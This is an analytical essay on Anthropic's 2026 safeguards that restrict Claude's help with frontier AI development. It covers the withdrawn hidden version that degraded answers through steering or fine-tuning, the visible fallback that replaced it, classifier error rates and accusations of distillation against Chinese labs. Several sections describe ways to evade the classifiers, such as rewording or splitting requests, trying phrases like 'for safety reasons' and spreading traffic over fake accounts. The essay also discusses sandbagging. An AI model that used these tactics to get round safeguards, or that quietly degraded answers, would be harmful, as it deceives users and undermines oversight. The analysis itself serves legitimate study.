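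Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* claims that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to retain the original's safeguards, and warns that authoritarian governments could then use the unprotected abilities for cyberattacks, disinformation and mass surveillance. The claim is plausible, since a rival that trains on Claude's answers about programming would pick up some skill at programming without ever seeing Claude refuse a question about anthrax. But distillation itself causes this loss, so a scrupulous developer with Anthropic's permission would also have to rebuild the safeguards. The claim also doesn't apply to development help, because a repaired training script contains no safeguards that could be lost, and whether the resulting model has any depends on the developer.

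The kind of breach probably matters. Running thousands of accounts under false names takes planning and a sustained willingness to deceive, and a developer that does this might well mislead regulators about its models too. Asking Claude about one bug from a personal account is closer to using the office printer for personal documents. In Interconnects, Lambert makes a related distinction about Chinese laboratories. He suspects that they trick models into revealing their reasoning, but he wouldn't have much sympathy with the American companies' complaints if the laboratories were only paying for the service and using it as intended, despite the ban.

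Chinese laboratories are a difficult case for another reason. Understanding AI inferred that Anthropic's restriction was aimed at rivals "especially in China". Anthropic bars customers there in any case, so a laboratory in Beijing breaks the rules by using Claude at all, whatever its safeguards. The breach shows where the laboratory is, and perhaps that it was willing to hide its location, but very little about how it tests its models.

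Even if developers who break the terms are more careless on average, the effect of excluding only those who obey may be modest. Suppose ten developers obey the terms, four of them careless, and ten don't, six of them careless. Under open access, all twenty get help, and half of them are careless. Under a contract alone, only the ten violators get help, so the careless share rises to 60%. But the number of careless developers getting help falls from ten to six, and for many dangers that number matters more than the share.

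To prevent model theft, Anthropic's scaling policy recommends security strong enough to keep out attackers not bound by a credible safety regime, and suggests that developers bound by one wouldn't need to treat each other as threats. This is a direct test of how a developer manages its risks. Willingness to break a competing-use clause is a poor substitute for that test, and Anthropic relies on it mostly because it can't see much else about the people behind an account.

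### Will violators also evade the safeguard?

A safeguard does reach violators, in a limited sense. The classifier checks a request regardless of whether the sender is honest, so lying about one's employer achieves nothing. But a developer willing to break a contract may also be willing to disguise its requests. It could describe a training run in bland terms, or split a problem into pieces that each look harmless. Evidence on how well such methods work comes later, but the same selection effect may favour violators who disguise their requests over those who don't.

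Suppose the safeguard still blocks 80% of the help for a casual violator, but only 30% for a determined one. The casual violator then progresses at 1.048 and the determined one at 1.168, compared with 1.24 for both under the contract alone. The determined violator now leads the honest rival by 0.168 and the casual violator by 0.12. Under the contract alone, all developers that ignored it gained an advantage. With the safeguard, the largest share of the remaining advantage goes to those best at evading it.

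These may be worse developers to favour. A student who gets a weaker answer from the fallback model will probably just use it, while a well-funded laboratory can assign someone to find out which wordings get through. If Anthropic's main concern is a large, secretive developer with weak safeguards, the 30% figure is the relevant one, and an average across all violators would be misleading.

A partly effective safeguard still helps. If it blocks 30% of the help that the determined violator still gets under the contract, the violator's speed falls from 1.24 to 1.168. Its lead over the honest rival shrinks from 0.24 to 0.168, so the selection effect is weaker in absolute terms. Even if the safeguard failed completely, the violator's speed would be no higher than 1.24. When *w* is 2, the contract alone does considerably more harm than open access, but the safeguard needs to block only 37.5% of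 the violator's remaining help to make the ban the better policy again, so blocking 30% would fall slightly short.

Evasion also takes effort. Someone has to write the disguised requests, put the answers back together, and check whether they are worse because Claude didn't know the whole problem. In Becker's terms, the safeguard lowers the gain from breaking the rule and adds a cost. Suppose the safeguard blocks 30% of the help and evading it costs $1 million in staff time. A rival that stood to gain $10 million would still make $6 million before any penalty, so it would go ahead. One that stood to gain $1 million would lose money by trying. The added cost therefore reduces the number of violators, but the remaining ones are those with the most to gain from the help.

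This reply is strongest when Claude's advantage over other models is small. Suppose Fable 5 would save a rival one month in a year compared with the next-best model, but evading the classifier would take the rival's engineers five weeks. The rival would do better to use the other model, so even a mediocre safeguard could stop a determined developer. But the safeguard would prevent a gain of only a month, so it wouldn't prevent much harm. If Claude pulled far ahead of its competitors, the stakes would be higher and developers would put much more effort into evasion.

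The safeguard might also make the contract easier to enforce. If an account triggers the classifier forty times in a week, with different wording each time, Anthropic has a reason to investigate who is behind it. Violations would then be more likely to be detected, provided that Anthropic looks at the pattern and that false positives don't obscure it. A careful violator would spread its attempts over many accounts to make the pattern harder to see.

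Permitted users are less likely to try to get around a block. When the classifier stops the weather service's engineer by mistake, she will probably accept the weaker answer, since disguising her question would take time and might put her employer's account at risk. The rival's engineer has already accepted that risk. Honest users who are blocked by mistake therefore lose the stronger model's full advantage, while violators can recover some of it. Vetted access, which means giving restricted abilities to users whose identity and purpose a company has checked, could in principle reverse this by making honesty the easier way to get help.

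## How did Anthropic's safeguards against frontier development work, and why was the hidden version withdrawn?

The safeguard described so far, which passes flagged requests to a weaker model and tells the user, was Anthropic's second design. The first, released with Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, did not tell users when it was triggered. If the engineer with the stalled training run had triggered it that day, Fable 5 would still have answered her, but Anthropic's software would have made the answer less useful.

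Anthropic disclosed this design on page 13 of a 319-page system card and replaced the description two days later. Willison (2026) preserved much of the original wording. The original description gave the same three examples of restricted work as the current card. In it, Anthropic estimated that the 0.03% of traffic affected would be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Even at those low rates, the safeguard could interfere a lot with a few customers' work. If every organisation sent the same amount of traffic, and all the affected requests came from 0.1% of them, the safeguard would weaken the responses to 30% of their requests. The affected organisations probably use Claude more than most. If they sent ten times the average traffic, the share would fall to 3%, which is still a hundred times the overall rate.

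### Three ways to weaken an answer

The original card listed prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning as examples of the methods. Anthropic didn't explain which it used for which requests, or how much worse the answers became.

Prompt modification changes the text the model reads before it answers. The software could, for instance, add an instruction to give only general advice. The engineer wouldn't see the instruction, and she would get a list of common reasons for idle chips instead of a diagnosis based on her logs.

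Steering changes the model's internal calculations. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, known as activations, and passes it to the next layer. Some patterns in these numbers correspond to recognisable features, such as a formal tone. To find such a pattern, researchers can run the model on two sets of texts that differ in that feature, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a steering vector, *v*. While the model is writing an answer, software can then replace the activations *h* with

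*h* + *αv*,

where *α* sets the strength of the change and a negative *α* suppresses the feature. A company that wanted to weaken development help could try to suppress a pattern associated with expert work on training code. If it pushed too hard it would probably damage other abilities, because many features share the same numbers.

Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning leaves those weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. In one common version, a large table of weights *W* becomes *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are two thin tables. If *W* is 10,000 by 10,000, it contains 100 million numbers. If *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows, the add-on contains 160,000, or 0.16% as many. A company could train an add-on that makes the model give mediocre answers about distributed training, and load it only for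 flagged requests, so that other requests would still go to the original model.

All of these methods need a detector to choose which requests they apply to, and Anthropic promised in the original card to make its detection more precise. The hidden and visible versions therefore differed mainly in what happened after a request was flagged and in how wide a range of requests the detector had to cover.

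Critics called the hidden version sabotage, a stronger word than Anthropic's announcement justified, since a company can make advice less useful without making it wrong. According to the withdrawn text, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Claude would "still respond helpfully" and its behaviour would otherwise barely change. But users had no way to check this.

### Two days in June

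Anthropic's launch announcement described the safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, but left out the hidden one. In a passage that Interconnects quotes, Anthropic promised to tell users whenever one of the described safeguards caused a fallback. Someone who read only the announcement could reasonably have concluded that Fable 5 had no hidden safeguards.

The backlash began within hours, and Goldman reports that it included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Some users already distrusted Anthropic because it had quietly changed Claude Code earlier in the year in ways that developers said made it worse.

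Late on 10 June, Anthropic announced the visible version of the safeguards. When triggered, it would switch users of Anthropic's apps to Opus 4.8 and give developers who connected to the model directly a refusal with a stated reason. Anthropic published the revised system card on 11 June. Few people probably saw much of the new version that month, because the export controls of 12 June led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5.

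Anthropic explained that users can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can have a narrower target, which had let the company release Fable 5 quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic called choosing the hidden version "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It also warned that the visible version would flag more harmless requests while the company improved the classifiers.

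thezvi gave the reversal an A+, because Anthropic didn't first try to defend the mistake in public, but gave the explanation a B-, because he wanted more about how the error had happened. Lambert praised the quick change in a note added to his Interconnects article, but wrote that it didn't fully repair the broken trust.

A visible fallback can affect more than one answer. In the apps, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. If the original question is still in the conversation, it may trigger the classifier again, although Anthropic says editing it often helps. If a developer has set up automatic fallback, later requests in the same conversation can go straight to the weaker model for about an hour. One false positive could therefore leave the weather service's engineer without Fable 5's help for most of a working session.

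### How often would a detector be right?

Few requests involve frontier development, so even an accurate detector's flags can be mostly wrong. Suppose 200 of every million requests (0.02%) are real frontier work. A detector that catches 90% of them flags 180. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,800, that adds about 1,000 requests, so only 180 of its roughly 1,180 flags, or about 15%, are correct.

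This detector would flag about 0.12% of traffic, four times Anthropic's estimate for the hidden safeguard. To flag only 0.03%, or 300 requests in a million, and still catch 180 real ones, it could wrongly flag only 120 of the other requests, or about 0.012%. Its flags would then be correct 60% of the time.

A visible classifier would probably have to flag more traffic, and thezvi uses 0.3% as an example. If it caught the same 180 real requests, it would also flag 2,820 others, so only 6% of its flags would be correct.

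| Share of traffic flagged | Real frontier requests flagged, per million | Other requests flagged, per million | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 180 | 120 | 60% |
| 0.12% | 180 | 1,000 | 15% |
| 0.3% | 180 | 2,820 | 6% |

Anthropic's estimate of 0.03% of traffic doesn't establish that the hidden safeguard was precise. For illustration, if real frontier work made up only 0.005% of requests, and a detector caught 90% of it while flagging 0.03% of all traffic, just 15% of the flagged requests would be real frontier work.

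Anthropic's later report of low volumes of false positives is ambiguous for the same reason. In the top row of the table, 120 mistakes in a million requests is a low volume, but it is 40% of all flags. A customer whose work has nothing to do with frontier models would care about the volume, but someone training a model for weather forecasts would care much more about how often the classifier wrongly flags work like hers.

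A flag can also identify the topic correctly when the person asking doesn't work for a rival. A lecturer preparing a class on distributed training asks the same questions as an engineer at a rival company. If a third of the 180 real requests came from people like the lecturer, only 120 of the 300 flags in the top row, or 40%, would stop a rival.

Information about the account could help separate them. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a help page for two later models, mentions that the company is factoring "account trust signals" into its safeguards. It doesn't list the signals or specify whether they affect this classifier. A long record of weather forecasting might count in the engineer's favour, but a new account at a small university would have no such record.

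### The case for hiding the safeguard

If users can see every decision a classifier makes, a rival can use that information to find a way past it. The rival sends a request, sees that it has been switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, changes a phrase and tries again. Each attempt produces a clear yes or no, so a program could test thousands of wordings without anyone reading the answers.

Users were soon comparing wordings in public. thezvi quotes one who claimed Fable 5 would help with research into how models work as long as he kept adding "for safety reasons" and never used the word "improve". thezvi presumes such posts were mostly jokes or guesses, but a rival could seriously try the same thing.

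Probing a hidden safeguard is slower because the rival has to judge whether Anthropic has weakened each answer, which may mean running the code and measuring the result. If the rival has never seen Fable 5's best work on a similar problem, it may not know what to compare the answer with. The rival could describe the same task in suspicious and innocent terms and compare the quality of many answers to each version, but that takes skilled staff and time.

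A hidden safeguard can also make fewer mistakes. If people can find the edge of a visible classifier and word their requests to fall just outside it, the company has to widen it, which catches more innocent requests. A hidden classifier can stay closer to its real target. thezvi thinks this was Anthropic's reasoning and that, judged only by the answers people received, the hidden version was the most user-friendly way to meet Anthropic's requirements.

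But if hiding works so well, it is odd that Anthropic didn't hide its safeguards against biological weapons, where evasion could do far more harm. One possible reason is that Anthropic gets at least some of what it wants by making answers about training code slightly worse, while a slightly worse answer about making a pathogen could still be dangerous, so Anthropic has to withhold it altogether.

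Time was probably another reason. Anthropic already ran classifiers on its models, including for biology, and the apology suggests that a robust visible classifier for frontier development would have taken longer to build. Lambert had asked in Interconnects why Anthropic didn't use a classifier to downgrade AI research requests, as it did in other fields. Anthropic's answer was, in effect, that it wanted to release the model sooner. That justifies misleading customers much less than a security need would, because Anthropic could have delayed the release or started with the higher false positive rate it accepted two days later.

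### What concealment costs

The simplest objection to the hidden version is that it was dishonest. Fable 5 launched at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of the Opus models. (A token is a fragment of text, often a short word.) A customer pays that price for the stronger model's help. If Fable 5 refuses her request, she can take it to another company, but if it gives her a deliberately weakened answer without telling her, she may keep paying and waste days on poor advice.

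Anthropic could reply that a rival who is breaking the contract has no right to good service. This is reasonable for rivals, but the detector will inevitably flag other people by mistake. In the example above, 120 of the 300 people who got weakened answers weren't doing frontier work.

Hidden weakening can also distort research about AI. Suppose a university team tests how well Fable 5 can speed up the training of large models, to warn the public if the ability is becoming dangerous. A hidden safeguard would lower the score, and the team would publish a falsely reassuring result. Understanding AI reports that critics worried about the effect on this kind of benchmarking.

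Visible safeguards lower scores too, but researchers can measure the effect. On the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1, Anthropic reports that Fable 5 hit a safety refusal and fell back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of trials. It scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5, which has the same weights. Readers can infer from these figures that the safeguards probably explain much of the gap. If Anthropic had hidden the interventions, Fable 5 would simply have seemed worse at coding.

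Research that uses Claude as a tool could go wrong in a similar way. Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. A researcher might ask Fable 5 to write code for two training methods and compare the results. If the detector flagged only one request, that method would get worse code, and she might wrongly conclude that the method itself was worse. The code might contain no error for her or a reviewer to find.

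The hidden safeguard also gave users reason to doubt answers that Anthropic hadn't weakened. thezvi notes that it affected 0.03% of requests, but if users suspected interference in 3%, they would doubt 100 answers for each one actually weakened. He concludes that openly downgrading ten times as many requests would do less harm.

Some of the reaction supports him. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, joked that Fable 5 would become "a bit dumb" at the AI part of Alzheimer's research. He was probably wrong about how far the safeguard reached, since most medical research is nothing like the work on Anthropic's list. But a worried medical researcher couldn't have checked whether the hidden safeguard affected her. With a visible safeguard, she can ask her question and see which model answers.

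Anthropic also loses corrections from users when it hides its mistakes. The weather service's engineer can't complain about a false positive if she doesn't know it happened. Anthropic could have its own staff review samples of flagged requests, but they would know less than she does about what the work was for. The visible version lets users report mistakes through a feedback command in Claude Code, a button in the apps or an appeal form for developers. Rivals can complain too, so Anthropic still has to decide which complaints to believe.

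### Did Anthropic make its own model misaligned?

AI safety researchers worry about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can, for instance to seem less dangerous in a test. The Fable 5 system card includes tests for it. The hidden safeguard looked like the same behaviour to many critics. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned AI".

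This stretches the usual meaning of misalignment, since Anthropic had chosen the behaviour and imposed it from outside. Claude wasn't pursuing an aim of its own that Anthropic would reject, and that difference is important when judging the risk that an AI system escapes its developer's control.

A bad answer affects an engineer in almost the same way whether the model was holding back or Anthropic's software was weakening it. If outside researchers looking for real sandbagging had found that Fable 5 did worse on AI research than its other abilities would suggest, they couldn't have told which was the cause. A company that wants outsiders to detect misaligned models has a strong reason not to make its own model appear to sandbag.

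thezvi points out that every AI company inhibits some of its models' outputs in ways users can't see, for example to keep them from being sexual or violent. So the hidden safeguard wasn't as unprecedented as some critics made it sound. But someone who asks for a violent story and gets a tame one can usually see that the model has held back. A programmer who gets mediocre code for a difficult problem may well assume that it was the best Fable 5 could do.

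### Is a notice in the system card enough?

Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing the hidden safeguard before anyone caught it. Claude would still have given helpful answers, so the safeguard might otherwise have gone unnoticed for a long time. Disclosure also let critics object, which got the policy changed within two days.

However, the notice told customers only that Anthropic might weaken some answers, which didn't help the engineer decide whether to trust the answer in front of her. In some ways a general warning is the worst basis for that decision, because it gives every customer a reason to be suspicious without a way to tell which answers have been weakened.

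Patients in a drug trial agree not to know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo, but researchers get their explicit consent first and usually tell them afterwards which they received. Anthropic instead put its notice in a long technical document that most customers would never read, and it didn't promise to tell anyone later.

A delayed notice might have been a reasonable compromise. Anthropic could have sent each organisation a monthly list of the answers it had weakened. A rival would then have had to wait weeks to learn whether a particular wording had worked. An honest user could have redone the affected work, though she might already have published her results or released her product.

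Anthropic could instead have notified only the affected organisations. If its estimate was right, more than 99.9% of customers could then have stopped worrying. But the notice would have told rivals that Anthropic had detected them, and they could have moved to new accounts.

For most purposes, disclosure in the system card wasn't enough, because a person who relies on an answer needs to know whether that particular answer was affected. The visible version tells users this in Anthropic's own apps, but not necessarily elsewhere. When another company builds a coding tool on Claude, Anthropic tells that company about the refusal and which model answered instead. The company decides whether to tell its users, so some could still get a weaker model's answer without knowing it, though Anthropic would no longer be the one hiding it.

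### Signs of distress in the model

Anthropic also examined whether the hidden safeguard might be bad for the model. The company studies the possible welfare of its models, though it doesn't claim to know that they have experiences. In its system card, Anthropic reports two concerns from developing the safeguard, which changed Claude's capabilities while it ran.

One was that early prototypes caused repeated failures in Mythos 5's reasoning, and copies of the model then showed what Anthropic calls apparent distress. Anthropic compares this to "answer thrashing", in which a model tries to give one answer, produces another, and keeps trying to correct itself. It tracked the problem through outward signs and probes, which detect particular patterns in a model's activations. Anthropic reports that the version released on 9 June caused no more apparent distress than the model showed without the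 safeguard.

The other was that the safeguard might go against Mythos 5's preferences. Anthropic gave Claude models internal documents about the safeguard and interviewed them, using both automated and human interviewers. Mythos 5 raised several concerns, and Anthropic says it had resolved the central ones by launch. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 prefers the later version, which forwards requests to another model, but still has some concerns about it.

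This is weak evidence about what, if anything, Mythos 5 feels. A model trained on human writing can produce distressed text without being distressed, and its stated preferences may depend on how Anthropic trained it and which documents it was given. Mythos 5's outputs repeatedly included requests for Anthropic to check its reports against evidence of its internal states. Still, forwarding a request takes little effort and avoids the problem if there is one.

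Interfering with a model while it works can disrupt its reasoning enough to be noticeable, which would defeat the purpose of a hidden safeguard. Anthropic therefore had to keep the interference gentle, which probably limited how much help it could withhold. By having a less capable model answer instead, Anthropic can withhold the full difference in capability without altering either model.

The hidden version also complicated Anthropic's safety testing, because altering a model's activations makes it slightly different from the model the company tested. The original card had a footnote about the alignment of models with this safeguard. When Anthropic switched to fallback, it deleted the footnote, saying it was no longer relevant.

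### Which models have the safeguard now?

Anthropic still restricts help with frontier development in its newest general-release models. Its help pages from October 2026 list the restriction for Fable 5, its successor Fable 5.1, and Opus 5.5, but Opus 5 doesn't have it. Mythos 5, which only selected partners can use, doesn't have Fable 5's classifiers either, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*.

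| Model | Classifier for frontier development? | What happens to a flagged request in Anthropic's apps |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 | Yes | An Opus model answers, with a notice |
| Opus 5.5 | Yes | Opus 5 answers, with a notice |
| Opus 5 | No | Not applicable |
| Mythos 5 | No | Not applicable |
| Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | Unclear | Unclear |

Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 have safety classifiers. Anthropic's developer documentation from November 2026 lists frontier development as a possible reason for a refusal, but doesn't specify which models can refuse for that reason.

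Anthropic says on its help page that it matches safeguards to each model's capabilities. That explains the difference between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, but not the one between Opus 5 and Fable 5. Opus 5 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 on Anthropic's capability index. A rival could therefore get help with its training infrastructure from Opus 5, with no classifier in the way, while Anthropic still restricted Fable 5, which was about as capable. Anthropic doesn't explain the discrepancy. Fable 5 may be better at particular tasks, such as writing kernels for unusual chips, or Anthropic may not have got round to removing an outdated restriction.

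Anthropic has also started billing developers for some requests that its classifiers refuse before the model produces any output, although it had promised not to in its guide to Fable 5. It bills for these refusals when the reason is frontier development, biology or an attempt to extract the model's reasoning, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards.

Charging for refused requests is unlikely to stop a serious rival. At Fable 5's launch price, a refused request of 1,000 tokens would cost one cent, so a rival could test 10,000 wordings for $100. Customers whose requests the classifier flags by mistake also pay for the refusal, and then pay again for the fallback model's answer.

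### Do other companies do the same?

No other large developer seems to have announced a safeguard that limits help with AI development in general. OpenAI publishes conditions of use but hasn't described a classifier that enforces them by weakening or rerouting answers about training infrastructure. Its known technical measures against rivals mostly concern distillation. In June, Understanding AI judged that Fable 5's filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model, even after Anthropic made them all visible.

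Google may have come closer to the hidden version. Some users claim that it secretly lowers the quality of Gemini's answers when it suspects that someone is collecting them to train another model. If so, Google has the same honesty problem with customers it flags by mistake. But its target is distillation, so it would have no reason to weaken an isolated answer about a stalled training run.

The lack of announcements is only weak evidence that other companies don't restrict development help. Users would soon complain about a visible safeguard, as they did about Anthropic's, but they might not complain about a hidden one. After the reaction to Anthropic's disclosure, a company that used a hidden safeguard would have good reason to leave it out of its system card.

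## Do safeguards reach the developers most determined to get round them?

In arguing for its safeguard, Anthropic assumes that some developers ignore the terms and that a classifier can stop them. In 2026, AI companies and the US government published a lot of evidence that developers ignore the terms, nearly all of it about Chinese laboratories distilling American models, but there is much less evidence that safeguards stop them.

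### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives in a memo on 12 February that it had observed accounts linked to DeepSeek employees finding ways around its access restrictions, according to a Reuters report in The News. It also said it knew that employees had written code to collect American models' outputs for distillation. Taipei Times (2026), carrying Bloomberg's account of the memo, adds that OpenAI had detected new methods designed to evade its defences.

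Eleven days later, Anthropic made its accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the 16 million exchanges Anthropic counted, Moonshot for 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for about 150,000, or 1%. Google and xAI have made similar complaints about Chinese companies, as Mahmood (2026) noted in testimony to Congress.

In June, Anthropic wrote to US senators about Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports a count of nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts between April and June. By September, Anthropic was accusing seven laboratories of having distilled Claude since its February post. The table gives the figures from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) and lists any help Anthropic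 says Claude gave with building models, besides supplying answers to copy.

| Laboratory | Period counted (2026) | Exchanges | Help with building models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Development infrastructure, reinforcement-learning environments, research on model architecture |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | None reported |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | None reported |
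| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Scoring and filtering training data, writing and testing tasks |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Rebuilding programming environments, judging answers |
| SenseTime | No total | No total | Writing its distillation pipeline, launching and monitoring training runs |
| MiniMax | No total | No total | None reported |

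The totals cover different lengths of time, so they are hard to compare. DeepSeek's daily rate, for instance, was more than three times Moonshot's.

The two counts for Alibaba are also hard to reconcile. Even if all 29 million exchanges in the June letter took place in May and June, another 122 million must have followed by the end of July. To reach that number, Alibaba would have had to sustain the campaign's peak, which Anthropic puts at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, for about 41 days, from around 20 June until the end of July. It seems more likely that Anthropic later found traffic it had missed or changed what it counted. If it did miss a large part of the biggest campaign it has ever measured, it could easily miss smaller campaigns too.

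### What could outsiders check?

Anthropic attributed the February campaigns using network addresses, technical data attached to requests, and in some cases reports from other companies that had seen the same behaviour. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with MiniMax's product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

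These methods are sensible, but only Anthropic has the logs. None of the three laboratories had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations, and in June Alibaba hadn't answered a request for comment from Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), instead quotes Tian Feng, who used to lead a research institute at SenseTime. He called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Less than three months later, Anthropic also accused SenseTime.

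China's commerce ministry responded in September, after US agencies had joined in the accusations. According to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), the ministry called the claims groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. Saying that everyone distills doesn't address the charge about false accounts.

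Outsiders have had the best chance to check the claims about Kimi K3, which Moonshot unveiled on 16 July. Six days later Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology policy director, said the government had information that Moonshot had used Fable to help develop it. *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reports that some experts doubted Fable could have been the main source, because so little time had passed between the two launches. Fable 5 was available for three days in June and about two weeks in July before K3 appeared. That might be long enough to fine-tune a nearly finished model, but hardly long enough to build one. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that other researchers pointed to a lack of evidence, and some to K3's own technical innovations.

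The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* describes a statistical analysis published by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. One would expect this if Moonshot had trained K3 on Claude's outputs, but a model could also pick up the name from ordinary web pages, because Claude's writing is all over the internet. Anthropic's September report also alleges that Moonshot had secretly forwarded some Kimi customers' requests to Claude and shown them Claude's answers. Moonshot hadn't yet released K3's weights when The Insider described the analysis, so some of the answers may really have come from Claude.

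In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the claim that Moonshot had trained K3 on a significant amount of Fable 5 data. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), calls distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. But some of its details are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and by the agencies' own account R1 came out early that year. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 for later updates, but the stated period would still be wrong.

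Several companies and government agencies have made similar accusations, so it's likely that large-scale distillation took place. But the agencies may have relied partly on the companies' own data, so their accusations aren't fully independent. How much distillation contributed to each Chinese model is much less certain.

### Is it only foreign firms?

The published cases make the problem look confined to a handful of unscrupulous Chinese companies, partly because of how Anthropic looks for violators. It bars Chinese laboratories from buying access, so they have to use resellers and false accounts, which its detection systems search for. An American rival can open an ordinary paid account and train on a few thousand answers without looking suspicious.

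Some signs suggest that American developers train on other companies' models too. The xAI allegations described earlier remain unproven, but Stanford researchers openly trained Alpaca on answers from one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models. More recently, the American start-up Thinking Machines reportedly used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data for its Inkling model. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) attributes that claim to the South China Morning Post.

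Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights for others to use, so using Kimi isn't equivalent to running thousands of false accounts. But if Moonshot trained Kimi on Claude's answers, Thinking Machines may have acquired some of Claude's abilities through Kimi, without using Claude or accepting Anthropic's terms. Once a distilled model is open, developers who have done nothing wrong also benefit from the distillation.

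American companies that accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data are also open to a charge of hypocrisy. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that the same American companies have been widely accused of training on others' work without permission. That doesn't make it any safer for a careless developer to acquire dangerous abilities.

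Anthropic's September report contains better evidence of carelessness than a broken contract. In it, Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot fed their own users' conversations into Claude, including names, email addresses and company data. In one case, a user whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military uploaded surveillance footage of a single person to what the user thought was Kimi, and Moonshot passed the request to an American company. If this is accurate, Moonshot was reckless even with customers it had strong reasons to protect. That makes it more plausible that Moonshot would be careless about dangerous capabilities, although handling personal data is a different job from testing for bioweapons risks.

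### What distillation reveals about development help

Distillation tends to be detectable because it requires so many answers. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which looks harmless on its own but suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations.

Suppose a detector has a 1 in 1,000 chance of noticing something odd about any single request. If the requests are independent, its chance of noticing at least one of *n* requests is

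1 − 0.999^*n*.

If a safeguard had a 0.1% chance of detecting each request, independently of the others, it would have a more than 99.99% chance of detecting at least one request in a campaign of 10,000, but only about a 2% chance if an engineer asked 20 questions about a stalled training run. The answers to the engineer's questions might help the rival more than thousands of distilled answers, so a low count of detected requests wouldn't mean that little help had leaked.

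The September cases include some development help. SenseTime's use of Claude to launch and monitor training runs closely resembles the stalled-run example. The US agencies also report that MiniMax used Claude Code for internal software development in late 2025. But these companies were discovered because they were distilling. A laboratory that asked only engineering questions would probably not appear in either document.

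The cases also don't test Anthropic's classifier for frontier development. Anthropic says that only one case in its September report involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, and that this was a distillation case. The others involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models from before Opus 5.5, the first Opus model Anthropic lists as having the classifier. So the evidence shows that large developers broke the contract to get help building models, but not whether the classifier would have stopped them.

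### Bans by region, identity checks and shared warnings

By February 2026, Anthropic was refusing commercial access to customers in China and to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. All seven laboratories in the September report are based in China, so the ban covered them, but they still got access, mostly through resellers. In one ten-day period, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 customer requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore or Japan. Anthropic also alleges that MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company with no obvious links to its parent, and a ban based on ownership can't be enforced when the owner is unknown.

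Banning accounts has had limited success. After Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. That must have taken some time and money, but the campaign still became the largest Anthropic has measured.

Identity checks could make new accounts harder to get. In February, Anthropic said it had strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes fraudsters exploited most often. By September it could also require identity checks from accounts that showed signs of resale or use in unsupported countries, and it banned those that failed. These checks are weaker against resellers that use credentials stolen from legitimate companies, since the real owner may pass. The February changes didn't prevent Alibaba's later campaign, though it might have been larger without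 them.

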